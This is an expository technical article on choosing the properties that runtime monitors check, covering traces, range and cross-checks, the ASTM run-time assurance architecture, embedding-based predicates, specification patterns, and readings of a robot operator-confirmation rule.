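# Choosing the property that a runtime monitor checks

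## What a runtime monitor does and what counts as a property

A runtime monitor is a program or circuit that reads observations of a running system and reports whether the system satisfies a stated property. Engineers attach monitors to aircraft, cars, robots, computer chips, ordinary software and AI agents. The practice is much older than the research field. Maler's *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* gives the examples of a car's speed, temperature and fuel indicators, and the airbag that inflates when a sensor detects a collision. The field is called runtime verification or runtime monitoring, and *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, says that its researchers do not agree on how the two terms differ.

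A monitor checks only the property that someone wrote for it. If a drone's monitor just compares altitude with a ceiling, it won't raise an alarm when the drone flies level into a building. The failures a monitor can catch therefore depend on which property the designer chooses and how precisely they write it.

Suppose a robot must ask a human operator before it acts. It requests an action, such as carrying a pallet across an aisle where people walk. The operator confirms or denies the request, and the robot then either executes the action or does not. Engineers can interpret the rule "the operator must confirm a requested action" in more than one way, and the faults a monitor catches depend on the interpretation.

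### From a running system to a verdict

Instrumentation is the code or wiring that extracts information from the system and passes it to the monitor. It may be a line of code that writes a log entry whenever the program calls a certain function, or wires on a chip's output pins. It produces either a series of events, such as "operator presses confirm", or a series of states, such as "speed 2.1 m/s, gripper closed". The ordered sequence from one run is called the trace. The trace is finite at any moment, even if the system could keep running for years.

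The choice of which events to record in the trace affects what a rule means. Bartocci and colleagues show this with a traffic light and the rule that red should follow green. If "follow" means "come as the very next event", the trace *green, green, red* breaks the rule because the instrumentation reported the green light twice. The trace *green, pedestrian button pressed, red* also breaks it, because somebody pushed a button in between. The lights behaved properly both times, but the rule was written for a different level of detail than the instrumentation recorded.

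The trace format also determines whether events can be simultaneous. Some formats allow only one event at each point. If the format allows a set of events instead, the operator's confirmation and the start of the robot's movement can coincide, and whoever writes the rule has to decide whether a confirmation at the same instant is early enough.

A property is a condition that each trace either satisfies or violates. Equivalently, it is the set of acceptable traces. For example, if the property bans execution without an earlier confirmation, the set includes *request, confirm, execute* but not *request, execute*.

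The specification is a different thing. It is a text, in a language with a defined meaning, that picks out the set. One property can have many specifications, and a text can easily miss the property its author had in mind. Bartocci and colleagues take the property that the yellow light never comes on immediately after the red one, and try to write it as a regular expression, a standard notation for patterns in sequences:

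((green | yellow)* red+ green)*

This pattern matches any number of greens and yellows, then one or more reds, then a green, with the whole block repeated any number of times. It fails to match the trace *green, yellow, red*, because the block has to end with a green. That trace doesn't violate the property. It is only incomplete, as every trace is when a monitor reads it in the middle of a run. The paper gets a better result by describing the bad behaviour instead. It matches the pattern "red yellow" against the end of the trace so far and treats a match as a violation.

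The monitor's code can also implement the specification wrongly, so developers usually generate it automatically from the specification. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, argue for this in aviation, on the grounds that handwritten monitoring code is hard to validate and may not keep up as aircraft grow more complex. Automatic generation helps prevent errors in the code, but it doesn't correct a specification that misses the intended property, like the regular expression above, or an intended property that was a poor choice.

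A monitor's verdict is its output at a given moment. It can be satisfied, violated, inconclusive (when the trace so far is not enough to decide), or, in some languages, a number. Researchers normally assume that a monitor never retracts a verdict of satisfied or violated. The verdict goes to a person or to other software. Maler summarizes this as "if some pattern is observed then do the right thing", where the right thing may be an alarm for a human operator or an automatic action.

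Maler also notes that the most useful pattern to detect is often a sign that a violation is near, rather than the violation itself. For example, if a quantity must stay below a limit, the monitor should raise a flag when it gets alarmingly close. When a service must grant every request within a deadline, the monitor should identify customers who have waited for most of that time, while the service can still meet the deadline.

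### One actual run, and no model of the system

Model checking, the best-known automatic method for proving that a design is correct, takes a mathematical model of the system and checks whether every behaviour the model can produce lies inside the set of acceptable traces. Monitoring checks only whether a single trace lies inside that set. Maler stresses that this requires no model, so the system can be any black box that produces traces.

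That matters because model checking requires conditions that physical machines rarely meet. Engineers need a very faithful model, a set of requirements that accurately separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and a system small enough for a computer to analyse. Maler thinks that only some hardware and software components, judged purely on what they compute, meet the first two conditions. A drone that steers by a neural network is far from meeting them. But monitoring covers less than model checking, because a monitor checks only runs that take place.

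Testing also examines actual runs, so it differs less from monitoring. A tester chooses inputs, runs the system on them, usually before release, and judges the results. A monitor needs only the trace, wherever it came from. Engineers can use the same monitor to judge thousands of simulated runs without inspecting plots by eye, and then leave it in place after the system goes into service.

In offline monitoring, the system writes its trace to storage and the monitor checks it afterwards. The monitor can therefore be slow and can read the complete run backwards as well as forwards, but it cannot prevent anything. Online monitoring takes place during the run, on a trace that is still growing, so the monitor has to work step by step without slowing the system much. It can be synchronous, where the system stops after each event until the monitor has processed it, or asynchronous, where the system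 carries on. Asynchronous monitoring slows the system less, but the verdict may come late.

A monitor that only observes the robot can report that somebody was in danger, but it can't keep people safe. It receives the event "robot starts moving", finds no confirmation in the trace, and raises an alarm when the pallet is already in the aisle. A gate can keep people safe because it is a monitor that holds an action back until it has decided whether the action is allowed. The movement command goes to the gate first and reaches the motors only if the gate allows it. Bartocci and colleagues describe software built this way, in layers, where monitors in the outer layers can suppress what the inner layers try to do. A gate has to decide based on what has already happened, and the time it takes to decide delays the robot.

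### The ASTM architecture: what depends on the verdict

Aviation has an industry standard for this kind of arrangement, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). Aircraft certification traditionally relies on design-time assurance, meaning evidence from the development process that each component will work as intended. Developers often cannot produce that evidence for a component that learned its behaviour from data, or for one they bought off the shelf without its source code. The standard offers an alternative called run-time assurance, in which the untrusted component may control the aircraft, but only with trusted components around it.

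ASTM, a standards organisation, calls the untrusted component the complex function. A safety monitor continuously evaluates the complex function's output, the behaviour of the aircraft, or both. A switch determines which component's commands get through. There are also one or more recovery functions, each simple enough for developers to assure by traditional methods. When the monitor detects trouble, it commands the switch to select a recovery function, and it may return control to the complex function once that function's behaviour is acceptable again. The full standard adds an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor relies on them. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" of the late 1990s, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a more capable, untrusted one.

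The complex function can be a person. In one of the ASTM standard's worked examples, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, the untrusted component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system doesn't intervene until impact is imminent. It then gives control to an autopilot that pulls the aircraft away from the ground, and afterward returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has fielded this type of system on its F-16 fighters. The standard also allows a human to serve as the recovery function.

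The standard distinguishes the predefined bounds, within which the aircraft is in a safe state, from the safety monitor trigger threshold, which lies inside those bounds. Crossing the threshold activates a recovery function. If the aircraft crosses the predefined bounds, the whole arrangement has failed. Because recovery takes time, the monitor checks a stricter property than the one the designer ultimately cares about.

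The gap between the two limits can be large. Suppose one drone follows another and must never come closer than 20 m. The follower can fly up to 10 m/s faster than the leader and can brake at 5 m/s², and the monitor samples the distance every half second. In the worst case, the follower closes 5 m before the next sample and another 10 m while braking. Triggering at 20 m would therefore be too late. The monitor has to trigger at 35 m or more, before any allowance for the time the switch itself takes. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems), Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) worked through a case of this type at NASA with a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs. They could prove the drones safe only after adding an upper limit on the interval between samples. They treated the follower's main controller as a black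 box but had to assume limits on the follower's speed. Choosing a sensible threshold usually requires at least a rough model of the system, even though checking a trace does not.

A threshold can also be too cautious. The monitor then takes control away from a complex function that was working properly, or control switches back and forth, which ASTM calls chattering. The standard recommends that designers set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent frequent switching.

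Even a well-placed threshold protects the aircraft only where monitor and recovery function are both up to the job. ASTM defines the coverage of the arrangement as

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

where D_RF is the set of operating conditions in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and D_M is the set in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour. Outside the overlap the arrangement guarantees nothing, and designers must not use it there. The burden of proof has moved, too. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if the complex function's job demands the highest level of assurance, the monitor and the other trusted components must reach that level in its place.

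### Safety, liveness and three questions about a property

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that a drone never leaves its permitted area or that a traffic light never turns yellow directly after red. Every run that violates the property has a bad prefix, a finite trace that violates the property however it continues, so a monitor can in principle catch the violation during the run.

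A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that somebody eventually gives the command to land. No finite trace violates it because the run can always continue in a way that satisfies the property, as Schirmer and colleagues observe of the landing command.

"Safety" is a technical term here. The rule about the yellow light is a safety property even if breaking it would hurt nobody, and "the fire alarm eventually sounds" is a liveness property even though people may die if it doesn't.

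Properties within these two classes still differ greatly in what a monitor must store and compute to check them. We can distinguish most of them by asking three questions.

Some properties require the monitor to keep a history. A monitor can check "the distance to the nearest person is at least 3 m" from the current reading alone. To check the confirmation rule, it must keep a record of button presses, because the robot's speed and position when it starts to move don't show whether the operator pressed a button ten seconds earlier.

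A monitor can check that one event precedes another from their order alone, but to check a time limit it must also know when the events happened. For example, Schirmer and colleagues quote a flight rule from the monitoring of a NASA experimental aircraft, which must reach 600 ft within 40 seconds of a takeoff command. A trace without timestamps cannot show whether the aircraft met this limit, even if it lists the events in the right order.

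A verdict may depend on the data events carry as well as their names. Suppose the robot has two open requests, one for the pallet and one for a drum of solvent, and the operator confirms only the pallet. If the events are only names, the trace is *request, request, confirm, execute*, which looks correct even if the robot has picked up the drum. To catch this fault, the monitor has to compare the actions that events belong to, so each event must identify its action.

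## Predicates on current readings

The simplest properties require only that a predicate hold at every moment of the run. A predicate is a true-or-false test on current values, such as "the distance to the nearest person is at least 3 m". The monitor does a little arithmetic on the latest readings, reports whether the predicate holds, and stores nothing for the next check.

### Range checks and cross-checks

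A range check compares one reading with a fixed lower limit, a fixed upper limit, or both. *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management* (Schumann, Rozier and colleagues) gives examples for the Swift, the NASA experimental aircraft with the 40-second takeoff rule. Its vertical speed must stay between −200 and 150 ft/min, and its battery voltage between 20 and 26.5 V. These numbers are illustrative. Each check takes one or two comparisons per sample and needs no memory. The vertical speed check catches both an aircraft that is descending too fast and a broken sensor that produces absurd values, but it can't tell the two apart.

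NASA distributes a program for such checks, the Limit Checker, with its reusable spacecraft software. It compares telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft transmits about itself, with predefined thresholds, and can start a script of commands when a value crosses one. NOS3's *Scenario*, a tutorial for a spacecraft simulator, shows how to combine several checks. A "watchpoint" is one comparison on one value, and an "actionpoint" joins watchpoints with Boolean logic (and, or, not). The tutorial's actionpoint reboots the spacecraft when it is in science mode and its instrument reports a nonzero status. The spacecraft restarts in safe mode with that actionpoint disabled, because the same readings could otherwise keep triggering reboots if the first one doesn't fix the instrument.

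A range check misses any wrong value that lies inside the range. If an altimeter freezes at 400 ft, every reading looks fine. A cross-check catches this by comparing two sensors that should agree, for example the altitude from GPS and the altitude from air pressure:

|h_GPS − h_baro| ≤ δ

This predicate requires a second sensor and a sensible choice of the tolerance δ. Healthy sensors also give slightly different readings, partly because they take them at different moments. If the aircraft climbs at 10 m/s and the readings are half a second apart, they differ by 5 m even when both sensors are working. A larger δ avoids these false alarms but delays detection, because the monitor detects the frozen altimeter only after the aircraft has climbed or descended by more than δ.

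With two sensors, the monitor can detect that one is wrong but not which one. With three, it can identify the faulty sensor by majority vote, as long as only one fails. Two sensors of the same kind may also fail together and keep agreeing, for example if ice blocks both pressure ports. This is a reason to compare dissimilar sensors, as Schirmer and colleagues suggest for position estimates.

### Envelopes and the stopping distance

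In an envelope, the limit on one reading depends on another reading. Schumann and colleagues require the Swift's airspeed to exceed its stall speed, the speed below which the wing no longer holds the aircraft up, but only when the aircraft is higher than the runway:

(alt > alt₀) → (V_IAS > V_S)

The arrow means "if … then". When the left side is false, the whole predicate is true, so a parked aircraft with an airspeed of zero raises no alarm. However, an altimeter frozen at runway height would silently disable the check in flight. The GPS check uses the same idea, and the precision it requires depends on whether the receiver can see one, two, three, or at least four satellites.

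Operators can also switch a whole set of limits at once. The documentation for COSMOS, a program for commanding and testing spacecraft, includes a script that replaces the limits set "DEFAULT" with "TVAC", a common abbreviation for thermal vacuum testing (Ball Aerospace, 2018).

The distance between a robot and a person shows why an envelope can be worth the trouble. Suppose the robot with the pallet moves at speed v. It takes a time t to react and then brakes at a constant rate a. It covers v·t while reacting. Braking to a standstill takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The gap it needs is therefore

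d_min = v·t + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 1 m/s², the robot needs 1 + 2 = 3 m to stop from 2 m/s, but only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 m from 1 m/s.

No single threshold suits both speeds. If the monitor triggers at 1 m, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels the whole metre before its brakes act and hits the person at full speed. If it triggers at 3 m, the robot is safe at both speeds, but at 1 m/s the monitor raises an alarm for everyone between 1 and 3 m away, though none of them is in danger. In a busy aisle that would happen all day, and people may start to ignore the alarm. If it triggers at 2 m, the fast robot still hits the person at about 1.4 m/s, and the slow one still stops for people it could safely approach.

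The predicate d ≥ v·t + v²/(2a) avoids this and still needs no memory, but it needs a speed reading, and any error in that reading shifts the distance limit. If the speedometer shows 1.8 m/s when the robot is doing 2 m/s, the computed limit is 2.52 m, almost half a metre short. If a heavy load or a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 5 m instead of 3. The formula also assumes that the person stands still. The robot takes 2.5 s to stop from 2 m/s, so somebody walking towards it at 1 m/s comes 2.5 m closer in that time.

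As with the two drones, t must also include the wait for the next sample. If the 0.5 s covers only the brakes and the monitor samples the distance every 0.2 s, the limit at 2 m/s rises to 3.4 m, plus an allowance for the monitor's computation and the switch.

### Noisy readings

Suppose the robot follows a person at 2 m/s and stays about 3 m behind. Its distance sensor has an error of a few centimetres, so it reports 2.98, 3.03, 2.97 and 3.01 m, and the predicate changes value with every sample. If each change stops or restarts the robot, the monitor causes the chattering that ASTM warns about.

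One remedy is hysteresis, which uses two limits instead of one. The alarm starts when the distance falls below 3 m and ends only when it rises above 3.2 m. At 3.1 m the verdict depends on whether the alarm was already on, so the check is no longer memoryless and the monitor has to store one bit.

Another remedy is to require several violations in a row. *Monitoring table maintenance* (Manganelli, 2010) describes how operators configured the checks on board the Herschel space telescope. Each check had a repetition number, the number of successive samples that had to fail before its status changed to failed. The same number had to succeed before it changed back. The monitor therefore needs a counter, and its verdict comes later. According to a related ESA procedure, *H FCP DHS 3028*, the sampling interval could be 0.125, 0.25 or 0.5 s, or any whole number of seconds. With a repetition number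 of 4, the status changed three samples after the first failure, which was 0.375 s at the shortest interval and 30 s at a 10 s interval.

A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 0.4 m while its monitor waits for two more samples taken 0.1 s apart, so t should also include this delay. A fault that produces alternating good and bad samples never triggers the alarm.

Separating the predicate from the alarm helps. Yamcs' *General Information*, part of the manual for a mission control program, describes this design. Operators can set the program to raise an event only after a certain number of violations, but it marks readings as out of limits from the first violation. Anyone who looks at the data later can still see the short violations.

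Designers can also smooth the readings, for instance with a moving average, or compare each reading with an earlier one. Schumann and colleagues distinguish the building blocks of their monitor that need internal memory, such as smoothing filters, from those that don't, such as threshold blocks. Comparing a reading with an earlier one also requires memory. In OMG's *MP-007 Dynamic telemetry check types*, an issue raised about a data standard for spacecraft, a contributor from the European Space Agency asked for these comparisons, called "delta checks", because the standard seemed to support only fixed ranges.

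Memory can introduce faults of its own. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 pitched nose-down over the Indian Ocean, injuring many people on board. *In-flight upset*, the report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how the aircraft's flight control computers cross-checked three values of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Normally they used the average of the first two values. If either of those deviated significantly from the other two values, they used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds. ATSB calls this method very effective, but it could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so wrong data from a single unit could make the aircraft pitch down even though the other two units were healthy.

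Such cases are very rare. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the investigators' finding that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. According to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), incorrect data from any one of the three units does not affect the redesigned method. A check without memory can in principle achieve this, because the median of three current values always lies within the range of the two good ones, whatever the third value is.

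### Missing readings

A reading can also fail to arrive, and the monitor may not detect this. In the NOS3 tutorial, the Limit Checker updates a watchpoint when a packet with its value arrives, but evaluates actionpoints once a second. If the packets stop, the watchpoint keeps its last result unless something else checks its age. A robot could then hit a person while the monitor still treats an old distance reading of 8 m as safe.

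To detect stale readings, the monitor can store the time of the latest reading and add a predicate such as "the reading is at most 0.3 s old". If messages are numbered, it can also check their sequence numbers. One of the specifications in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) checks that the sequence number increases from each message to the next, which exposes repeated or reordered messages. A stricter check, that the number increases by exactly one, also exposes lost messages. Both checks are simple, but the monitor must store the previous number.

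Ball Aerospace notes that some devices return zeros when switched off, which would violate the limits on their readings. COSMOS therefore lets operators group a device's readings and disable their limits when they power it off. This removes the false alarms, but somebody has to remember to enable the limits again.

Whoever writes a predicate has to decide what it returns when its input is missing, because otherwise the result depends on the programming language's rules. Many programs represent a missing number by a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and in standard floating-point arithmetic a comparison such as < or ≥ is false whenever either side is NaN. For ordinary numbers, a monitor that raises an alarm when "distance < 3 m" is true behaves the same as one that raises an alarm when "distance ≥ 3 m" is false, but when the distance is NaN, only the second raises an alarm.

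When a predicate's reading is missing, "unknown" is a more accurate value than true or false. A check that uses the predicate can still have a known result. For example, "the distance is at least 3 m or the robot is standing still" is true for a stationary robot even if the distance is unknown. If the result of the whole check is unknown, a gate should normally block the action. A monitor that only raises alarms can report a sensor fault, which is more useful to the operator than a false report that somebody is too close.

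Checks that use earlier values have the same problem at the start of a run, when no earlier value exists. Schirmer and colleagues consider drawing attention to such gaps an advantage of specification languages. One of their examples compares the average altitude in one second with the average in the previous second. For the first second, it substitutes the current average for the missing one, so the difference is zero and the check passes.

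### When the input is an image or text

No simple comparison on a camera's pixel values shows whether a person is standing in the aisle. Designers usually add a trained detector and treat a person as present if its score exceeds a threshold. Text poses the same problem. If the operator types "yes, once the forklift has gone", a search for the word "yes" would count this as a confirmation, although the robot should wait. A classifier or a language model may do better, but it will also sometimes be wrong.

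Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, object that each new concept, such as a gripper "dropping" an object, may need a new detector. They define predicates on embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computes from an image, and similar scenes tend to get nearby embeddings. The engineer supplies one or more reference images of the concept, and the encoder turns them into target embeddings. For the current embedding z, the monitor computes the distance to the nearest target:

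δ(z) = min d(z, z_g), over all targets z_g

The predicate is true when the distance δ(z) is at most the threshold ε. In one example, the targets show a gripper that has not grasped an object, and ε is 0.409. The distance in four successive frames is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the predicate becomes false in the fourth, where the robot grasps the object. The margin ε − δ(z) is the predicate's robustness. Embedding Temporal Logic combines these predicates with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

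The predicate's results depend on the threshold ε, and the paper describes two ways to choose it from runs with known truth values. One is to pick the value with the highest F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "true" results that are correct) with recall (the share of actually positive frames that the predicate labels "true").

The other method aims at high recall. For each calibration run, it takes the largest distance among the frames that show the concept, which is the hardest case in that run. It then sets ε to the k-th smallest of these n values, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 40 runs and α = 0.1, ε is the 37th smallest value. The predicate then has at least a 90% chance of finding every positive frame in a new run.

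This guarantee holds only if the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same conditions in no particular order. New lighting in the warehouse could violate this assumption. The guarantee also puts no limit on false positives. That is acceptable if the predicate describes a danger, because the false positives are needless alarms. But if the predicate is "the aisle looks empty", a threshold chosen for high recall makes the monitor more likely to let the robot into an occupied aisle.

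Kapoor and colleagues first tested the method on 100 runs of a simulated vehicle whose true position they knew. For the predicate for reaching a goal, the high-recall threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. With the F1 threshold, the predicate for an area to avoid had a recall of 0.94 but a precision of 0.69, so almost a third of its detections were false. It was still correct in 96.5% of frames, because the vehicle was rarely in that area.

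On simulated robot arms, Embedding Temporal Logic had an average F1 score of 0.817, against 0.790 and 0.751 for two other methods that use embeddings. This small lead disappears with the high-recall threshold, which gives 0.789. On five tasks from DROID, a collection of recordings of real robots, its average was 0.813, against 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. Embedding Temporal Logic got the order of the steps right in four of the five tasks, and Qwen2-VL-2B in two. But Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, and Embedding Temporal Logic used an encoder trained on DROID, so the comparison shows little about what larger models could do.

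### How errors reach the rules

Any rule that uses a predicate inherits its errors and can make them worse. Suppose a predicate for "the robot is in the forbidden area" is wrongly true in 1% of frames. If the errors were independent, the rule "the robot never enters the forbidden area" would raise a false alarm in 63% of runs of 100 frames, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Real errors cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would probably be lower. For the rule "the robot eventually reaches its goal", a single false positive can instead hide a failure, because it satisfies the rule permanently and the monitor never reports that the robot failed.

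Another DROID experiment by Kapoor and colleagues shows how a rule's correct results can hide an inaccurate predicate. They used 25 recordings of a robot grasping and then releasing an object, 15 of them for evaluation. The predicate for "released" had a recall of 1.000, a precision of 0.162 and an agreement with the ground truth of 0.163. These numbers imply that the predicate evaluated to true in more than 99% of frames. Yet they report that the monitor correctly identified the order, hold and then release, in every recording.

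That result is weaker than it sounds. If "released" is almost always true, the monitor will report a release after almost any moment of holding. Every recording did contain a release, so the monitor was right each time, but it would probably have reported one even if the robot had never let go.

The paper attributes the low precision to the images. A gripper approaching an object with open fingers looks much like one that has just released it. The true value of "released" in this experiment depended on whether the gripper was open and had held something earlier. Where two such images are the same, no encoder or threshold can separate them, because the two cases differ only in what happened before the image was taken.

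### Why some properties need memory

The confirmation rule has the same difficulty. Consider two runs:

- Run A: request, confirm, execute
- Run B: request, execute

Ten seconds later, the robot is in the same place in both runs, with the same pallet and at the same speed, so everything the monitor can read at that moment, x, is also the same. A memoryless monitor computes its verdict from x alone, as some function f(x), and therefore gives both runs the same verdict. But run A complies with the rule and run B violates it, so the monitor is wrong about one of them, however many sensors contribute to x and however sophisticated f is.

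An engineer could add to the readings a flag that becomes true when the operator confirms. The two runs would then differ in x, and a simple predicate could distinguish them. But the flag is itself a memory of the confirmation that another component keeps, so the monitor's verdict depends on whether that component sets and clears the flag at the right times.

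## Stimulus and response, and the case of operator confirmation

A monitor for the confirmation rule has to record earlier events, and which ones depends on how its author reads the rule. Many rules about the order of events take one of two forms, response or precedence. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) includes both in a catalogue of patterns, or templates that engineers fill in with the events of their own system. A response property requires that whenever a stimulus occurs, the response follows. A precedence property requires that an event occurs only if an enabling event came before it.

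Response and precedence properties are easy to confuse. The property specification patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications* contains the response property that pressing the button at a landing guarantees that the lift will arrive there with its doors open. The corresponding precedence property is that the lift opens its doors at a landing only if somebody has pressed the button there. A lift that stops at every floor all day, whether or not anyone has pressed a button, satisfies the response property but violates the precedence property. If the lift is broken and never moves, it satisfies the precedence property, but it violates the response property once somebody presses a button.

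Neither pattern pairs events one to one. One arrival can be the response to ten presses, and one press can enable any number of later arrivals. Dwyer and colleagues point this out and suggest variations for stricter rules. Their basic precedence pattern also requires the enabling event to come strictly first, so a confirmation at the same instant as the robot's movement would be too late.

### Scopes

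Many rules apply only during part of a run, which Dwyer and colleagues call the scope. They distinguish five scopes. For the confirmation rule, these could be:

| Scope | Part of the run | When the robot needs confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All of it | Always |
| Before | Up to a given event | Until an engineer ends the trial period |
| After | From a given event onwards | Once the warehouse has opened |
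| Between | From one event to another, if the second one occurs | From a person entering the aisle to the aisle being clear |
| After-until | From one event to another, even if the second one never occurs | The same, including when the aisle never clears |

The difference between the last two matters to a monitor. Suppose a person enters the aisle and the robot moves without confirmation a minute later. With the after-until scope, the monitor can report the violation at once. With the between scope, the rule applies only if the aisle later clears, so the monitor has to wait until it does. If the run ends before then, it contains no violation. A gate therefore needs the after-until scope.

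Whoever writes a property also has to decide whether its scope includes the endpoints. For properties of states, the scopes of Dwyer and colleagues include the moment they begin and exclude the moment they end. So a robot that starts to move the instant a person enters the aisle violates the rule, but one that starts the instant the aisle clears does not.

### How common the patterns are

Dwyer and colleagues tested whether the properties people write fall into a few patterns. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. The specifications concerned systems such as communication protocols, avionics and databases, and their authors had written them for checking models, not for monitoring. Of these, 511 (92%) matched a pattern. Response accounted for 245 (44%) and precedence for only 26 (5%). Most of the others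 required that a condition always hold (119) or that something never happen (85). The scope was global in 438.

The 92% figure may be slightly too high. The three researchers, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the specifications, and the matches include some of the roughly ten faulty specifications, counted because their intended meaning was clear. However, the three most common patterns ranked in the same order among the specifications written by outsiders.

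Later studies tried the patterns on requirements from industry. Filipovikj, Nyberg and Rodriguez-Navas (2014), in *Reassessing the Pattern-Based Approach for Formalizing Requirements in the Automotive Domain*, took 100 requirements from the truck manufacturer Scania and expressed 70 of them with patterns. Another 24 described data or configuration instead of behaviour, so the patterns again covered 92% of the behavioural requirements. Precedence (25) was more common than response (11), whereas an earlier study at Bosch had used response more often. Filipovikj and colleagues think that ambiguous requirements and people's understanding of the systems affect which of the two patterns people choose.

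One of the Scania requirements is that when the parking brake signal has the status "Error" or "Not Available", the software shall use the replacement value "Not Set". The researchers could write this as a response property, in which the value eventually becomes "Not Set", or as a condition that holds from then on. The engineer probably wanted neither, because the response property lets the software use the faulty value for an hour before replacing it, and the other version makes the software keep the replacement value even after the signal recovers.

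*Specifying Industrial System Requirements using Specification Patterns* cautions that experts in formal methods did this work in the earlier studies, so the results don't show that ordinary engineers can apply the patterns. The patterns may also cover some industries better than others. In *Specification patterns from research to industry*, Bianculli, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012) compared published case studies with a bank's own specifications and concluded that research did not fully meet some of industry's needs.

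*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) presents a separate catalogue for robots, built from 245 mission requirements in the scientific literature. In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) tested an extended version of it on 116 requirements for space robots and similar systems. Only 41 fitted an existing pattern unchanged, and 34 of those were reactions, the catalogue's name for kinds of response. Another 52 needed a variant, often one that limits the rule to a system mode, which is a kind of scope.

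Etumi and colleagues also had to decide whether each condition was a trigger or a holding condition. A trigger requires the response when the condition becomes true, and a holding condition requires it for as long as the condition is true. For example, suppose a robot must sound its horn when a person is within 3 m. The robot must beep once when the person comes within that distance if the condition is a trigger, but must keep sounding the horn until the person moves out of range if it is a holding condition.

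How often a pattern appears in these surveys is a poor guide to whether a monitor should check it. Response was nine times as common as precedence in the 1999 survey, but a gate can't enforce a response property about the operator because it can't make the operator answer. It can enforce a precedence property about the robot by holding back the robot's movement.

### Six readings of the confirmation rule

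"The operator must confirm a requested action" can be a response property or a precedence property, and each of these has several versions:

1. **Eventual confirmation:** the operator eventually confirms every request.
2. **Timely answer:** the operator confirms or denies every request within T seconds.
3. **Earlier confirmation:** the robot executes nothing before some confirmation.
4. **Single-use confirmation:** each execution uses up a confirmation that the operator gave after the latest request and has not revoked.
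5. **Recent confirmation:** at each execution, the latest confirmation is at most D seconds old.
6. **Matching confirmation:** the robot executes an action only if the operator has already confirmed the same action.

A monitor can check most of these with a small state machine, which has a few states and moves between them when certain events occur. *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors* (2021) describes one for the rule that a robot's battery must never fall below 20%. It stays in the state "idle" until the robot's software requests the battery level, then moves to "get". If the reply is above 20%, it returns to "idle". When the experimenters set the level to 10% by hand, it moved to "failure". This machine receives the level only when other software requests it, so the battery could drop below 20% unnoticed between requests.

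A monitor for eventual confirmation needs only two states. A request moves the machine to "pending", and a confirmation moves it back to "idle". A completed run violates the rule if it ends in "pending", but this is a liveness property, so the monitor can't detect a violation during the run. For a timely answer, a denial also moves the machine back to "idle", and a timer starts with the oldest open request. If the timer reaches T, the machine moves to "violation".

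Checking for an earlier confirmation needs only one bit of memory. The machine starts in "locked", the first confirmation moves it to "unlocked", and it stays there for the rest of the run. An execution in "locked" is a violation.

Single-use confirmation needs three ordinary states and "violation". The table shows the next state for each event:

| Current state | Request | Confirm | Deny or revoke | Execute |
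|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Waiting | Idle | Idle | Violation |
| Waiting | Waiting | Approved | Idle | Violation |
| Approved | Waiting | Approved | Idle | Idle |

The step from "approved" back to "idle" uses up the confirmation. A new request also cancels an unused confirmation, because the operator gave it before seeing that request. (A temporal logic can express the same rule in one line.)

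To check for recent confirmation, the monitor stores the time of the latest confirmation and compares it with the clock at each execution. To check for matching confirmation, it stores a list of the actions the operator has confirmed, which takes more memory as the list grows.

### Testing the readings on six runs

Suppose successive events are 4 seconds apart, T and D are both 10 seconds, and nothing happens after the last event. If a trace has no letters, all its events concern the same pallet. The second column shows whether a sensible person would accept the run.

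| Trace | Acceptable? | 1. Eventual | 2. Timely | 3. Earlier | 4. Single-use | 5. Recent | 6. Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| request, confirm, execute | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| request, execute, confirm | No | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| request, confirm, execute, request, execute | No | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| request, confirm, revoke, execute | No | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
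| request, deny | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| request A, request B, confirm A, execute B | No | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| *Whom the reading tests* | | *Operator* | *Operator and interface* | *Robot* | *Robot* | *Robot* | *Robot and interface* |

Eventual confirmation is the worst option. It treats a legitimate denial as a violation, so an operator who wants to avoid violations must approve every request. It also accepts a robot that moves first and gets confirmation afterwards, because the rule places no condition on execution.

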